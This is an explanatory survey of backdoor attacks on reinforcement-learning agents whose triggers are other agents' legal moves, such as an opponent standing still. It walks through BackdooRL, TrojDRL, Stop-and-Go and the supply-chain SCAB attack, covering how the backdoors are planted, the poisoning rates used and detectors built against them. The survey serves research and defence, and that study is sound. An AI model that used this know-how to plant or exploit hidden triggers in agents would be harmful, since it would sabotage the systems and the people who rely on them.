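# Backdoors in competitive and cooperative multi-agent policies

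## What is a backdoor set off by another agent's behavior?

A backdoor, also called a trojan in some papers, is behavior hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, occurs. Researchers first described backdoors in image classifiers. For example, someone can train a network to read traffic signs correctly but misread a stop sign with a particular sticker on it. Later work extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where the model takes a series of actions, such as moves in a game or maneuvers in traffic. In this setting, another agent can trigger the backdoor by how it moves, for instance by standing still for a few steps, which the rules allow.

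A behavioral trigger is a trigger made of another agent's legal actions. The backdoored agent is the one that carries the backdoor, a clean agent is one without a backdoor, and the triggering agent is the opponent or other unit that performs the trigger. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated games: wrestling and running figures in the MuJoCo physics simulator, Atari games, and small StarCraft battles.

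### Policies, returns and two-player games

A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, its policy picks an action, and the environment changes and sends back the next observation. A reward function scores each step with a number. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the observation is the screen, the actions are up, down and stay, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. An episode is one full match.

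The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won now. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Because the expected return is an average, rare events barely affect it, which leaves room for a backdoor. Two policies can earn the same return over thousands of ordinary matches and still act quite differently in a situation that almost never comes up.

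When two players share an environment, what each one faces depends partly on the other's actions. *BackdooRL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), which describes itself as the first attack of this kind on competitive players, uses the standard model for such contests, the two-player Markov game, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. The model has a set of states $S$, two action sets $A_1$ and $A_2$, a transition rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions, and two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. In Pong, for example, the player on the right can see on the screen that the left paddle is staying still, so a behavioral trigger needs no other channel.

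Suppose now that the second player's policy $\pi_2$ never changes. Its moves can then go into the transition rule:

$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

The same substitution works for the reward. The result is a one-player problem in which the opponent is part of the environment, like gravity, and any single-player learning method can be used. Whoever picks the opponent therefore picks part of the environment in which the learner trains. The reduction holds as written only if the opponent's move depends only on the current state. An opponent halfway through a four-step trigger has to keep count, and the count is not part of $s$, so it is hidden from the learner.

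### Teams

In a cooperative game, several agents pursue one goal. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent receives only its own partial view of the state, and the team receives a single reward that depends on the state and on all the agents' actions together. Because no agent sees the full state, remembering past observations usually helps. Amato therefore defines each agent's policy as a mapping from its history of observations and actions to its next action, and warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. The shared reward also helps an attacker, because a loss lowers every agent's reward by the same amount and so doesn't reveal which agent was at fault.

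Most cooperative systems train centrally and act separately. During training, in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state, the other agents' policies, or a joint estimate of how well the team is doing. During play, each agent has only its own history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that many algorithms share this design principle, and that the central critic, the network that estimates the value of the joint play, is not used after training.

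Three of these algorithms appear in most of the attack experiments. VDN (value decomposition network) learns a separate value function for each agent and takes the team's value to be their sum, $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i$. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network, constrained so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. MAPPO trains each agent's policy with PPO, which improves the policy in small clipped steps, and uses a central value function to guide the training. In all three, each deployed agent chooses its actions separately, and no central network checks the joint result.

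### The two-branch rule

BackdooRL contains the plainest definition of a backdoor in a policy. The attacker has two policies, one that plays to win and one that fails as fast as it can, and combines them:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{before the trigger} \\ \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{after the trigger} \end{cases}$$

The attacker trains a single network to act like both policies instead of writing the rule as explicit code. Wang and colleagues point out that a user who opened such a program would find the branch and the variable that records whether the trigger has occurred. In the trained network, the rule exists only in the parameters, where it is much harder to find.

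A working backdoor has to meet two requirements. When the trigger occurs, the attacker's chosen response must follow with high probability; the share of triggers that produce it is the trigger success rate. When no trigger occurs, the agent must play as a clean one would, and its results in that condition are its clean performance. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write both requirements in terms of action probabilities:

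$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x))$$

The backdoored policy matches a clean policy on an ordinary input $x$, but matches the attacker's target policy when the trigger is applied to $x$.

Backdoored agents don't always respond to the trigger by losing quickly. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the agent performs a short fixed sequence of actions and then returns to normal play. In *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an attack on teams, the trigger starts a set number of steps, called the attack period, during which the backdoored member misbehaves in ways that mislead its clean teammates.

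### From a patch on the screen to a move in the game

The earliest backdoors in this field had nothing to do with other agents. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, trained Atari players whose trigger was a patch of 3×3 pixels in the upper left corner of the latest frame. For each pixel, with $\lambda = 1$ inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered input is

$$\tilde{s} = (1 - \lambda)\, s + \lambda \Delta$$

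where $\Delta$ is a shade that stands out against the background. During training the attacker stamped the patch on a few states. In the targeted version of the attack, the reward in those states became +1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it took any other. The poisoning rate, the share of training in which the attacker shows the trigger, could be tiny: 20,000 states out of 80 million, or 0.025%, were enough for targeted attacks.

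Kiourti and colleagues define the attacker's aims in terms of expected reward. Without the patch, the backdoored policy should earn nearly as much as a normally trained one, and with the patch it should earn as much less as possible. This is a looser requirement than *BehaviorGuard*'s, because two policies can earn the same reward while acting differently. Such differences can help a defender. Yu and colleagues report that backdoored policies shift their action probabilities even when no trigger is present, and they base a detector on this shift.

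*TrojDRL* adds a third condition, one that later work on behavioral triggers has more trouble with. A clean policy should perform about equally well with and without the trigger:

$$\left| R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\pi^*, \tilde{\mathcal{E}}) \right| < \epsilon_2$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the clean policy, $\mathcal{E}$ is the ordinary environment and $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ is the environment with the trigger. Without this condition, a drop in score is weak evidence of a backdoor, since the trigger might confuse any player. The condition is easy to believe when the trigger is nine pixels in a corner, and the Atari results support it. But an opponent that freezes for half a second changes the game itself, and a clean policy may well play differently against it.

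To use a patch, the attacker must also write into the agent's input while the agent is playing, which is trivial in an emulator but hard nearly everywhere else. In BackdooRL, Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. An attacker in another car can change what the self-driving car's camera picks up by driving in front of it, but cannot delete a landmark from the scene. With a behavioral trigger, the attacker chooses only an action $a_2$, and the transition rule carries the effect into the other agent's next observation. This gives the attacker less control over what the other agent observes. A patch is identical each time, but when a wrestler stands still as a trigger, the distance, the angle and whatever else is going on in the match all vary. The wrestler also loses a few steps of the match by standing still.

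Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, planted a backdoor in the controller of a simulated autonomous car. The car drives on a circular road where human-driven cars fall into waves of braking and accelerating, which a single autonomous car with a trained controller can smooth out. The attackers retrained the controller on a mixture of genuine examples and trigger examples. The trigger was a particular combination of speeds and positions among the surrounding cars, which a malicious human driver could help to bring about. In the congestion attack, the trigger made the autonomous car brake or accelerate in a way that brought the waves back. In the insurance attack, it made the car speed up and hit the car in front, so that the owner could file an insurance claim. With no trigger present, the controller lost at most 1% of its cumulative reward.

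BackdooRL says that the malicious vehicle in this experiment sets off the backdoor by accelerating or braking. This simplifies the attack somewhat, since the controller reacts to the resulting speeds and distances, and acceleration and braking are also the harmful responses. BackdooRL also treats the traffic attack as a restricted form of tampering with observations, arguing that the controller does not interact with the other vehicles. This seems too strict, since the controller drives one of the cars on the road. A better reason to count *Stop-and-Go* as a precursor is that its trigger is a single configuration at one moment. Yu and colleagues call such triggers instant, as opposed to sequential triggers, which stretch over several steps. Most later behavioral triggers are sequential.

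### Why memory matters

The words "after the trigger" in the two-branch rule refer to the past. The backdoored agent is supposed to keep failing after the opponent has stood still and gone back to moving normally. So the rule is not really a function of the current state, although its notation suggests it is, and something has to store the fact that the trigger occurred.

In a hard-coded program a true-or-false variable does this. In a neural network the job falls to a recurrent policy, one with internal memory, commonly of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory). Murphy's notation makes the mechanism easy to follow:

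$$z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(z_t)$$

A policy with memory updates its internal state $z$ with every observation $o$ and acts on $z$. A trigger leaves a trace in $z$, which can affect the agent's actions for as long as it lasts. A policy without memory acts only on the latest frame or a fixed stack of recent frames. If the trigger happened before the oldest frame in the stack, the policy must respond to the same recent frames in the same way whether or not the trigger occurred. The trigger can still affect the agent's actions if it left visible changes in the game, or if the agent is already falling and its posture shows this in the recent frames.

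Short triggers suit the attacker because a long one is easier to spot and takes up more of the match. But an LSTM's memory of the trigger fades. Wang and colleagues estimate in BackdooRL that it lasts at most hundreds of steps, so they wanted an agent that would lose quickly, before it forgot the trigger. Cooperative agents usually have memory already, because those with partial views need it for ordinary play. Fang and colleagues observe that most popular cooperative algorithms use recurrent networks for this reason. An attacker can use the same memory to hold a trigger.

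Liu and colleagues compared the two designs in three Atari games. Each network received the ten most recent frames, and the LSTM could carry information from further back. The trigger was four steps in which the opponent did nothing, and during training the opponent started it with 3% probability. The learners used either PPO or DQN, a method that learns a value for each action.

| Game | Learning method | Trigger success rate, no memory (CNN) | Trigger success rate, LSTM |
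|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PPO | 34.4% | 48.0% |
| Pong | DQN | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Boxing | PPO | 35.0% | 91.3% |
| Boxing | DQN | 33.8% | 86.5% |
| Surround | PPO | 67.3% | 83.2% |
| Surround | DQN | 53.4% | 84.4% |

The LSTM was the more vulnerable design in all six pairings, in Boxing by more than fifty percentage points. These results don't measure how long a network can remember a trigger, because the response came immediately after the trigger and lasted only four steps, so ten frames were enough to cover both. Liu and colleagues explain the LSTM's greater vulnerability by the fact that the reward for the bad response arrives later in their attack, and networks that handle long-term dependencies are better at learning the connection. Memory isn't strictly necessary, since a network without any responded to two-thirds of the triggers in Surround, but it becomes necessary when the misbehavior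 has to continue after the evidence of the trigger is gone.

### What the attacker has to control

Someone has to get the backdoor into the policy, and the published attacks differ widely in how much control over training this takes.

The most powerful attacker trains the whole policy. BackdooRL assumes that a user who lacks the computing power or the simulator hires a developer or downloads a finished policy, and that the developer can train it however they like before handing it over. The user may inspect the program for odd structure but cannot find a backdoor by reading the parameters. Kiourti and colleagues considered this attacker and also a weaker one, who supplies only the environment while the user runs the training. The weaker attacker can falsify states and rewards but cannot dictate the agent's actions.

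An attacker may need to retrain only one member of a team. Fang and colleagues start with a clean, trained team and train one agent's policy further, altering some of its observations and rewards but not the network's structure. They say the attacker could be one of several parties who each contribute an agent to a shared system, or a contractor to whom a user has outsourced the training.

An attacker needs the least access when it supplies only an opponent for the learner to train against. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the learner's owner runs the training honestly but lets the learner practice against a policy obtained from outside. That policy receives its own observations and makes legal moves, like any other opponent. It cannot directly change the learner's inputs, rewards or parameters, and can influence the learner only through how it plays, including by losing at chosen times.

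Liu and colleagues consider the stronger assumptions unrealistic, arguing that anyone with that much access would not need a backdoor. This is a fair point about an attacker who has broken into the user's own servers. It is less convincing for a hired developer, who has full control during training but loses it after delivery, and could use a backdoor to regain some control. The realism of the sparring-partner scenario is also open to question. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from the public repository Hugging Face, but that count is not limited to game-playing policies and does not show how often anyone trains against a downloaded opponent.

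Once a policy with a behavioral trigger is in use, the attacker needs only to play in the game or have an accomplice who does. In a two-player match, any opponent who knows the trigger can perform it. In the StarCraft version, a human player moves an enemy unit close to the backdoored agent and has that unit carry out the required steps.

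## How can an opponent's moves switch a trained player from winning to losing?

In BackdooRL, the attacker first trains a policy that loses as fast as possible. The attacker then records games in which a scripted agent plays to win until its opponent performs the trigger, and plays to lose from then on. Finally, the attacker trains one recurrent network to imitate the recordings. The attacker controls all of the training, so they can include the trigger as often as they like.

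### The four games

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in MuJoCo simulator games from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). Each player controls either a humanoid with 17 motorized joints or a four-legged "ant" with 8.

In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face, and each tries to reach a finish line behind the other. The first to arrive gets +1000 and the other gets −1000. If neither arrives, both get −1000. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent runs and the other blocks. The runner loses if it doesn't get through, so there are no ties. In Sumo, an agent wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent has fallen. If the opponent falls before any contact, the match is a tie, and Bansal and colleagues again give both agents −1000.

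An agent in these games observes its own joint angles and velocities, the contact forces on its body, and the opponent's relative position and joint angles. Bansal and colleagues list no velocities for the opponent, so a single observation shows where the opponent's limbs are but not whether they are moving. A network generally has to compare several observations to recognize that an opponent is standing still, so memory helps it detect the trigger as well as remember it.

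### Training an agent to lose quickly

An agent that does nothing will usually lose, but it may take a while. In Run to Goal (Ants), an idle ant blocks its opponent's path, and the opponent spends many steps getting around it. Stepping aside first and then stopping would be faster. Wang and colleagues didn't want to design such behavior by hand for every game, so they adapted a method that Adam Gleave and colleagues published in 2020 for training opponents to beat one particular policy. They froze the other player, which turns the match into a one-player problem, and used PPO to train an agent that maximizes

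$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( c - R_1(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \right), \qquad c < 0$$

The minus sign in front of $R_1$ reverses the purpose of the game, since whatever used to cost the agent points now earns them. The constant $c$ is a fine for every step that the game continues. Over a game of $T$ steps, the fines add up to

$$|c| \, \frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $c = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the discount that Bansal and colleagues used, the discounted penalty totals about 44 points over a 50-step game and about 79 over a 100-step game.

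Discounting favors a quick loss even without the per-step penalty $c$. After the change of sign, the −1000 for losing becomes +1000, which is worth about 780 if the game ends after 50 steps and about 610 if it ends after 100. The penalty matters more when the game also gives rewards along the way. Bansal and colleagues begin training with such rewards, including +5 for every step in which a humanoid keeps its body above a set height and −5 for every step in which it does not. With the sign reversed, an agent lying on the ground would collect 5 points a step and have a reason to prolong the game. A value of $c$ below −5 would cancel that gain. Wang and colleagues give neither their value of $c$ nor the details of the step-by-step rewards, so it is hard to tell how much the penalty affected their results.

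The backdoored agent needs to lose quickly because its LSTM's memory of the trigger fades. If it is still standing when it forgets the trigger, it may start playing well again and win, but forgetting makes little difference once it has fallen or let its opponent past.

Wang and colleagues compared the fast-failing policy with an idle agent by counting the average number of steps each took to lose to a normal opponent:

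| Game | Fast-failing agent | Idle agent | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 223.48 | 265.79 | 16% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 53.56 | 109.87 | 51% |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 62.96 | 71.68 | 12% |
| Sumo (Humans) | 40.23 | 60.87 | 34% |

The humanoids lose within a few dozen steps. The ant takes more than 200 on average, which is long for a memory that lasts hundreds of steps at best. Wang and colleagues report that in a random sample of 500 games, most of the backdoored agent's matches lasted 60 to 70 steps. Those must be mainly humanoid games, given the ant's average.

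Later experiments support the choice of a fast-failing policy. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) built a detector for these backdoors and also trained agents whose hidden behavior was to stand idle or move at random. When triggered, these agents lost at most 39.4% of ant games and 75.9% of humanoid games, fewer than agents with the fast-failing policy. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues slowed the failure to see whether a patient attacker could evade their detector. The agents took 14% to 59% longer to lose, and the attack lost more than 19.6% of its effect in every game. In three of the four games, it did little more damage than ordinary play. But the slower policy was also worse at losing, as Guo and colleagues point out, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fading memory from that of a weaker hidden policy.

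### Copying two policies into one network

To produce the training data, the attacker plays the scripted two-branch agent against an opponent that performs the trigger with probability $p_{\text{trg}}$ and otherwise plays to win. The scripted agent can read a true-or-false flag in the opponent's program, so it never misses a trigger or reacts to a false one. The recorded games include ordinary matches and matches in which the opponent performs the trigger and the scripted agent deliberately loses.

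Wang and colleagues' formula for the opponent seems to contain two slips. It assigns the opponent the losing policy in the middle of the trigger, although the text describes an opponent that performs the trigger actions and otherwise tries to win. It also resets the flag to false when the trigger ends. If implemented as printed, this reset would return the scripted agent to its winning policy, and the recordings would contain no lasting failure to imitate. Reproducing the attack requires a flag that stays true after the trigger ends.

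The last step is behavioral cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on recorded actions. The network $\pi$ sees the observations from each game $i$ and adjusts its parameters to reduce its total error

$$\sum_i \sum_t \ell\left(\pi(s_i^{(t)}),\, a_i^{(t)}\right)$$

where $a_i^{(t)}$ is the action the scripted agent took and $\ell$ measures how far the network's action is from it, for example by the squared difference. Wang and colleagues leave the flag out of the recorded observations. The network has to work out from the opponent's body whether the trigger has occurred.

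A short calculation shows why training pushes the network to do so. Let $h$ be everything the agent has observed so far, and let $q(h)$ be the share of recorded games with that history in which the trigger has occurred. With squared error, the best action for the network to output is the average

$$\hat{a}(h) = (1 - q(h))\, a_{\text{win}}(h) + q(h)\, a_{\text{fail}}(h)$$

If the history makes clear whether the trigger has occurred, $q(h)$ is close to 0 or 1 and the network plays either the winning or the losing policy. If the network fails to detect the trigger or retain that information, its lowest-error output is a blend of winning and losing movements, which copies neither policy well and leaves a large error. The error shrinks only as the LSTM learns to detect the trigger and retain that information. In the experiments, a two-layer LSTM reliably learned the hidden behavior after about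 150 passes through the recordings.

A weakness of the method is that the recordings contain only opponents that play to win and opponents that perform the trigger. Training therefore does not determine how the network will respond to a clumsy, random or merely unusual opponent.

### What the trigger did to the results

Wang and colleagues played 1,000 games to estimate the winning rates in each environment. They tested the backdoored agent with and without the trigger, and played two clean agents against each other as a baseline.

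| Game | Condition | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | Trigger | 23.8% | 2.4% | 73.8% |
| | No trigger | 49.9% | 5.1% | 45.0% |
| | Clean agents | 51.0% | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | Trigger | 9.9% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| | No trigger | 47.1% | 0.7% | 52.2% |
| | Clean agents | 47.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | Trigger | 17.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
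| | No trigger | 49.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| | Clean agents | 49.5% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
| Sumo (Humans) | Trigger | 10.9% | 54.7% | 34.4% |
| | No trigger | 28.1% | 42.2% | 29.7% |
| | Clean agents | 35.5% | 34.4% | 30.1% |

The trigger lowers the backdoored agent's win rate in all four games. In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues give the drop as 17% to 37%, meaning percentage points. The proportional loss is larger. The humanoid in Run to Goal, for example, wins about four-fifths fewer games.

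Wang and colleagues also write that the trigger makes the agent lose 4% to 33% more often, which is true of three games. But in Run to Goal (Humans), the trigger mostly produces draws, raising ties from 0.7% to 69.3% while losses fall from 52.2% to 20.8%.

Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues count the extra ties as damage because the backdoored agent wins less, which is reasonable if the goal is sabotage. But a rival who wants to win the match is better off without this trigger, because it cuts the rival's own winning rate from 52.2% to 20.8%. If both players lose 1000 points for a draw, as in the original game, the triggering agent's average final reward drops from +44 to −584.

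The scoring probably helps to explain the draws. In Run to Goal, the agent receives −1000 whether it loses or ties, so training a policy to collect as little reward as possible doesn't favor losing over tying. The penalty for each step only favors whichever bad result comes sooner. A humanoid's fall also doesn't win the match for its opponent, which must still run to its own finish line after standing still for part of the match. An attacker who wanted losses could score a loss as worse than a draw when training the fast-failing policy. Wang and colleagues don't report trying this.

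In Sumo, losses rise by less than five points and ties by more than twelve. A humanoid that falls before contact ties the match instead of losing it, so making the agent fall too early can deny the attacker a win. Wang and colleagues therefore delayed the trigger in Sumo until about 60 steps into the game, when the wrestlers were more likely to have made contact. In the other three games, the trigger came at the start. The results from those games show that the agents respond to unusual opening moves, but they are weaker evidence that the agents would respond to the same trigger in the middle of a match, when both bodies are already moving.

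Without the trigger, the backdoored agents' winning rates are within about one percentage point of clean agents' rates in three games. In sumo, however, the backdoored wrestler won 28.1% of its games, while a clean one won 35.5%. If each figure rests on 1,000 independent games, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the 7.4-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Wang and colleagues call the performance comparable, but a user who tested this wrestler thoroughly could notice that it ties too often.

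Wang and colleagues don't report how often a clean agent wins against an opponent that performs the trigger, so readers can't tell from the table how much of each drop the backdoor caused.

### Why stand still?

A good trigger has to be different enough from normal play for the network to recognize it, but not so strange that a person watching would notice. Wang and colleagues chose standing still as a compromise, and describe the trigger as invisible to the human eye. They report no test with human viewers, and the claim is doubtful for the longer triggers. Guo and colleagues give 25 steps as the default length when they rebuild the attack. In a humanoid match that lasts 60 or 70 steps, the triggering agent would stand idle for more than a third of the game.

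Wang and colleagues varied the length from 5 to 100 steps. Each cell below gives the backdoored agent's wins, then its ties; the rest are losses.

| Trigger length | Run to Goal (Ants) | Run to Goal (Humans) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo (Humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 40.9% / 3.0% | 11.2% / 84.8% | 27.8% / 0% | 15.9% / 81.3% |
| 10 steps | 31.7% / 3.1% | 14.9% / 84.6% | 19.9% / 0% | 8.7% / 86.8% |
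| 30 steps | 16.5% / 5.2% | 0% / 85.5% | 0% / 0% | 10.0% / 57.9% |
| 50 steps | 17.4% / 4.6% | 0% / 95.0% | 0% / 0% | 9.1% / 55.7% |
| 100 steps | 5.0% / 0.7% | 0% / 90.6% | 0% / 0% | 8.7% / 54.5% |

Longer triggers generally work better. The ant barely responds to five steps of stillness but wins only one game in twenty after a hundred steps. The humanoids respond to much shorter triggers, and in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass they never win after triggers of 30 steps or more. Guo and colleagues similarly found that ants trained on a 25-step trigger responded best to one of 40 steps. The ant network seems to need more steps of the trigger to switch to losing, or perhaps to keep losing through a game of more than 200 steps.

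Results for the longest triggers are hard to interpret in the humanoid games. A 100-step trigger can outlast the whole match, and an opponent that stands still throughout cannot reach its finish line in Run to Goal, so some of the draws at that length must come from the opponent's inactivity. The five-step trigger is more informative, because it takes very little of the opponent's time and 84.8% of games still end in a draw.

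Two other triggers worked about as well as standing still. When the opponent shifted to the left, the backdoored agent's winning rate was 22.9% in Run to Goal (Ants), 2.9% in Run to Goal (Humans), 21.8% in You Shall Not Pass and 6.0% in Sumo. When a humanoid opponent bent its left arm, the rate was 4.0% in Run to Goal, 0% in You Shall Not Pass and 3.7% in Sumo. Bending the arm was more effective than standing still in all three humanoid games, possibly because a network can recognize an arm's position from a single observation. With these two triggers, 74% to 89% of the Run to Goal and Sumo matches still ended in ties, so ties are not limited to opponents that stop moving.

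Raising the poisoning rate made the triggered ant lose more often in Run to Goal (Ants), the only game in which Wang and colleagues varied the rate. With the trigger in 10% of the training data, the ant still won 44.2% of its games and lost 52.5%. Its wins fell to 40.7%, 32.6% and 26.0% at rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and its losses reached 70.6% at the highest rate. These rates are far higher than the 0.025% of states that Kiourti and colleagues needed for a pixel patch in Atari. A developer with full control of training can poison that much data, but an attacker who could slip only a few games into someone else's training data would get little from this method, at least with ants. Wang and colleagues add that higher rates make the attack easier to notice, but they don't report how the ant played without the trigger at each rate.

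### Later attempts to rebuild the attack

Wang and colleagues published no BackdooRL result for Sumo with ants. Guo and colleagues ran dozens of experiments with the attack there but did not get a useful backdoor. The backdoored ant mostly stood still, the games ran very long, and many ended in ties. Guo and colleagues asked Wang's team about this, and the team attributed it to the ant's stability, which lets both agents stay motionless throughout the match.

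The explanation is plausible. Bansal and colleagues had already suggested something similar to explain why ants and humanoids learned best from different mixes of past opponents. An ant moving at random may still be a good Sumo opponent on a small arena, whereas a humanoid moving at random can't stand and loses within a few steps. A humanoid needs constant skilled control to stay upright, so corrupting that control for a moment is enough to bring it down. An ant that stops moving remains standing on four legs, and its opponent still has to push it out of the ring or overturn it. The attack's success in the humanoid games is therefore probably due partly to the humanoid's instability, as well as to the backdoor.

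Guo and colleagues had a different problem with humanoid Sumo. Their backdoored wrestlers often collapsed in response to movements that were not the trigger, including those of an untrained opponent. They suspect that the network overfitted to the normal opponents in its recordings and, in effect, learned to fail whenever the opponent looked unfamiliar. Such a backdoor is easy to set off by accident, so the agent's owner might discover it by testing the agent against a few bad players.

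Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, rebuilt the attack in both versions of Run to Goal and found a much weaker effect with humanoids. Their backdoored humanoid won 34.7% of its games against triggering opponents, while a clean agent won 47.0%. The gap was 12 points, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured a 37-point drop between games without the trigger and games with it. The two comparisons differ in design, and the agents and triggers may differ too, but the 37-point drop should not be treated as typical.

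Chen and colleagues also tried to set off the backdoors with random movements, running up to 1,000 games from each of 500 random seeds. The search found at least one sequence that set off the backdoor for 58.6% of seeds with ants, but only 3.0% with humanoids. Counting a seed after one success in up to 1,000 games is a lenient standard, and Chen and colleagues note that an ant's limited range of motion makes chance successes more likely. Even so, the humanoid backdoor in Run to Goal appears to be fairly specific to its trigger, while the ant backdoor responds to a wider range of movements than its designer chose.

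## Can the backdoor be planted by an agent that only plays against the learner?

In BackdooRL, the attacker trains the agent that will later lose. In the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB), which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the owner trains the agent and the attacker supplies only an opponent for it to train against. Occasionally the opponent performs a trigger. If the learner responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent plays badly for a while and lets the learner score. Because the learner earns more points by responding this way, ordinary training reinforces the response without anyone falsifying a reward, and the response stays in the policy after the opponent is gone.

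### The parts of the partner

The partner needs a standard policy that plays to win. The owner believes they are downloading this policy, and the partner uses it most of the time.

It also needs a losing policy, for handing points to the learner. Standing still isn't always enough, since a motionless paddle in Pong can still block the ball. The attacker also doesn't know how good the learner will be at the time, and a beginner may miss a chance that a skilled player would take. Liu and colleagues therefore train the losing policy with a max-min objective. In symbols, with $G_1$ for the learner's return and $\pi_1$ for its policy, the natural form is

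$$\max_{\pi_{\text{lose}}} \; \min_{\pi_1} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ G_1 \right]$$

The inner minimum represents a learner that scores as little as it can, and the losing policy must still give that learner as many points as possible. Wang and colleagues trained BackdooRL's fast-failing policy against a single frozen opponent. That approach would suit SCAB less well because the learner keeps changing. Even with this objective, a Pong learner that misses every ball will not score, however badly its partner plays.

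The last component is a detector that infers the learner's actions from how the scene changes, because the partner receives only its own observations. In Pong, for example, a paddle that is higher than it was a moment ago has moved up. Liu and colleagues report that their detector is more than 99.5% accurate.

A small program connects these parts by switching the partner between four states. In the winning state, the partner follows its standard policy. From time to time it enters the triggering state and performs the trigger, which in the main experiments is doing nothing for four steps. It then enters the observing state, in which the detector checks the learner's moves. If they match the wanted response, the partner enters the rewarding state and follows the losing policy before returning to the winning state. Otherwise it returns to the winning state immediately.

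### Why the learner picks up the response

Suppose that ordinary play, from some moment in the match onward, is worth 5 to the learner. Giving the response lowers that value by 1, because the learner wastes a few moves and its opponent can take advantage. If the partner gives away points worth 3 when the response follows the trigger, the response is worth 5 − 1 + 3 = 7, and the learner does better by giving it. Without the trigger, the partner gives nothing away, so the response is worth only 4 and the learner does better to play normally. A learner that estimates these values correctly will therefore respond to the trigger and otherwise play well, which is what the attacker wants.

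The learner also has to recognize the trigger. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything the learner has observed, that the partner has just performed a trigger and will reward the response. If the response costs $c$ and the gift is worth $g$, responding pays when

$$q\,g > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{c}{g}$$

In the example, the learner should respond to a pause if the chance that it will bring a gift is more than one in three. But players also pause for innocent reasons. If the standard policy often leaves the paddle in place for four steps, many pauses will bring no gift, and the learner will have little reason to respond. The attacker could lower the threshold to one in nine by offering a gift worth 9, but the learner would then respond to more innocent pauses, and its clean performance would drop.

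Mistakes by the detector hardly affect this calculation. If the detector has to read four moves correctly and independently gets each one right 99.5% of the time, it recognizes about 98% of genuine responses. The response is then worth about 6.94 instead of 7.

Chance may be more of an obstacle, because the learner has to produce the response at least once before the partner can reward it. A beginner choosing at random among up, down and stay in Pong would produce a particular sequence of four moves about once in 81 tries. The attacker has to show the trigger often enough for this to happen while the learner is still trying things out.

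How much the learner gains when its partner loses on purpose also depends on the partner's standard policy. The learner gains a lot if the partner normally plays well, but little if it was already winning nearly every point. So a strong standard policy helps the attacker both by making the partner worth downloading and by making its deliberate losses more rewarding to the learner.

In SCAB, the learner's training works as it should, since giving the response after a trigger is the best way to play against its training partner. The owner wrongly assumes that the resulting policy will also suit other opponents, who may perform the trigger and then exploit the response.

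*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack that needs even less access but depends on a weakness in the learner. The attacker can only add messages to the learner's observations, and the messages have no effect on the game or the rewards. The attacker can still plant associations during training and use them afterwards, for example to make a simulated robot arm reach for a yellow circle when its owner had trained it to reach for a blue one. But Lu and colleagues prove that such messages cannot influence a learner that stores a separate entry for every situation in a table, provided the table starts out treating all messages alike. The attack works only because a neural network shares parameters between situations, so learning about one changes its behavior in another. SCAB would also work on a table-based learner if the table had entries for recent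 history, because the response does earn more points.

The two attacks also differ in how much preparation they take. The cheap-talk attacker improves its messages by repeatedly running the learner's whole training. In Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task, this meant training 8,388,608 learners from scratch. A SCAB attacker can prepare the two policies and the detector without simulating the learner's training.

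### When the partner has too little to offer

An attacker who controls the learner's partner can't always control the learner. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related attack without a trigger. The attacker changes the partner's usual policy during training just enough that the learner's best response is a policy the attacker chose.

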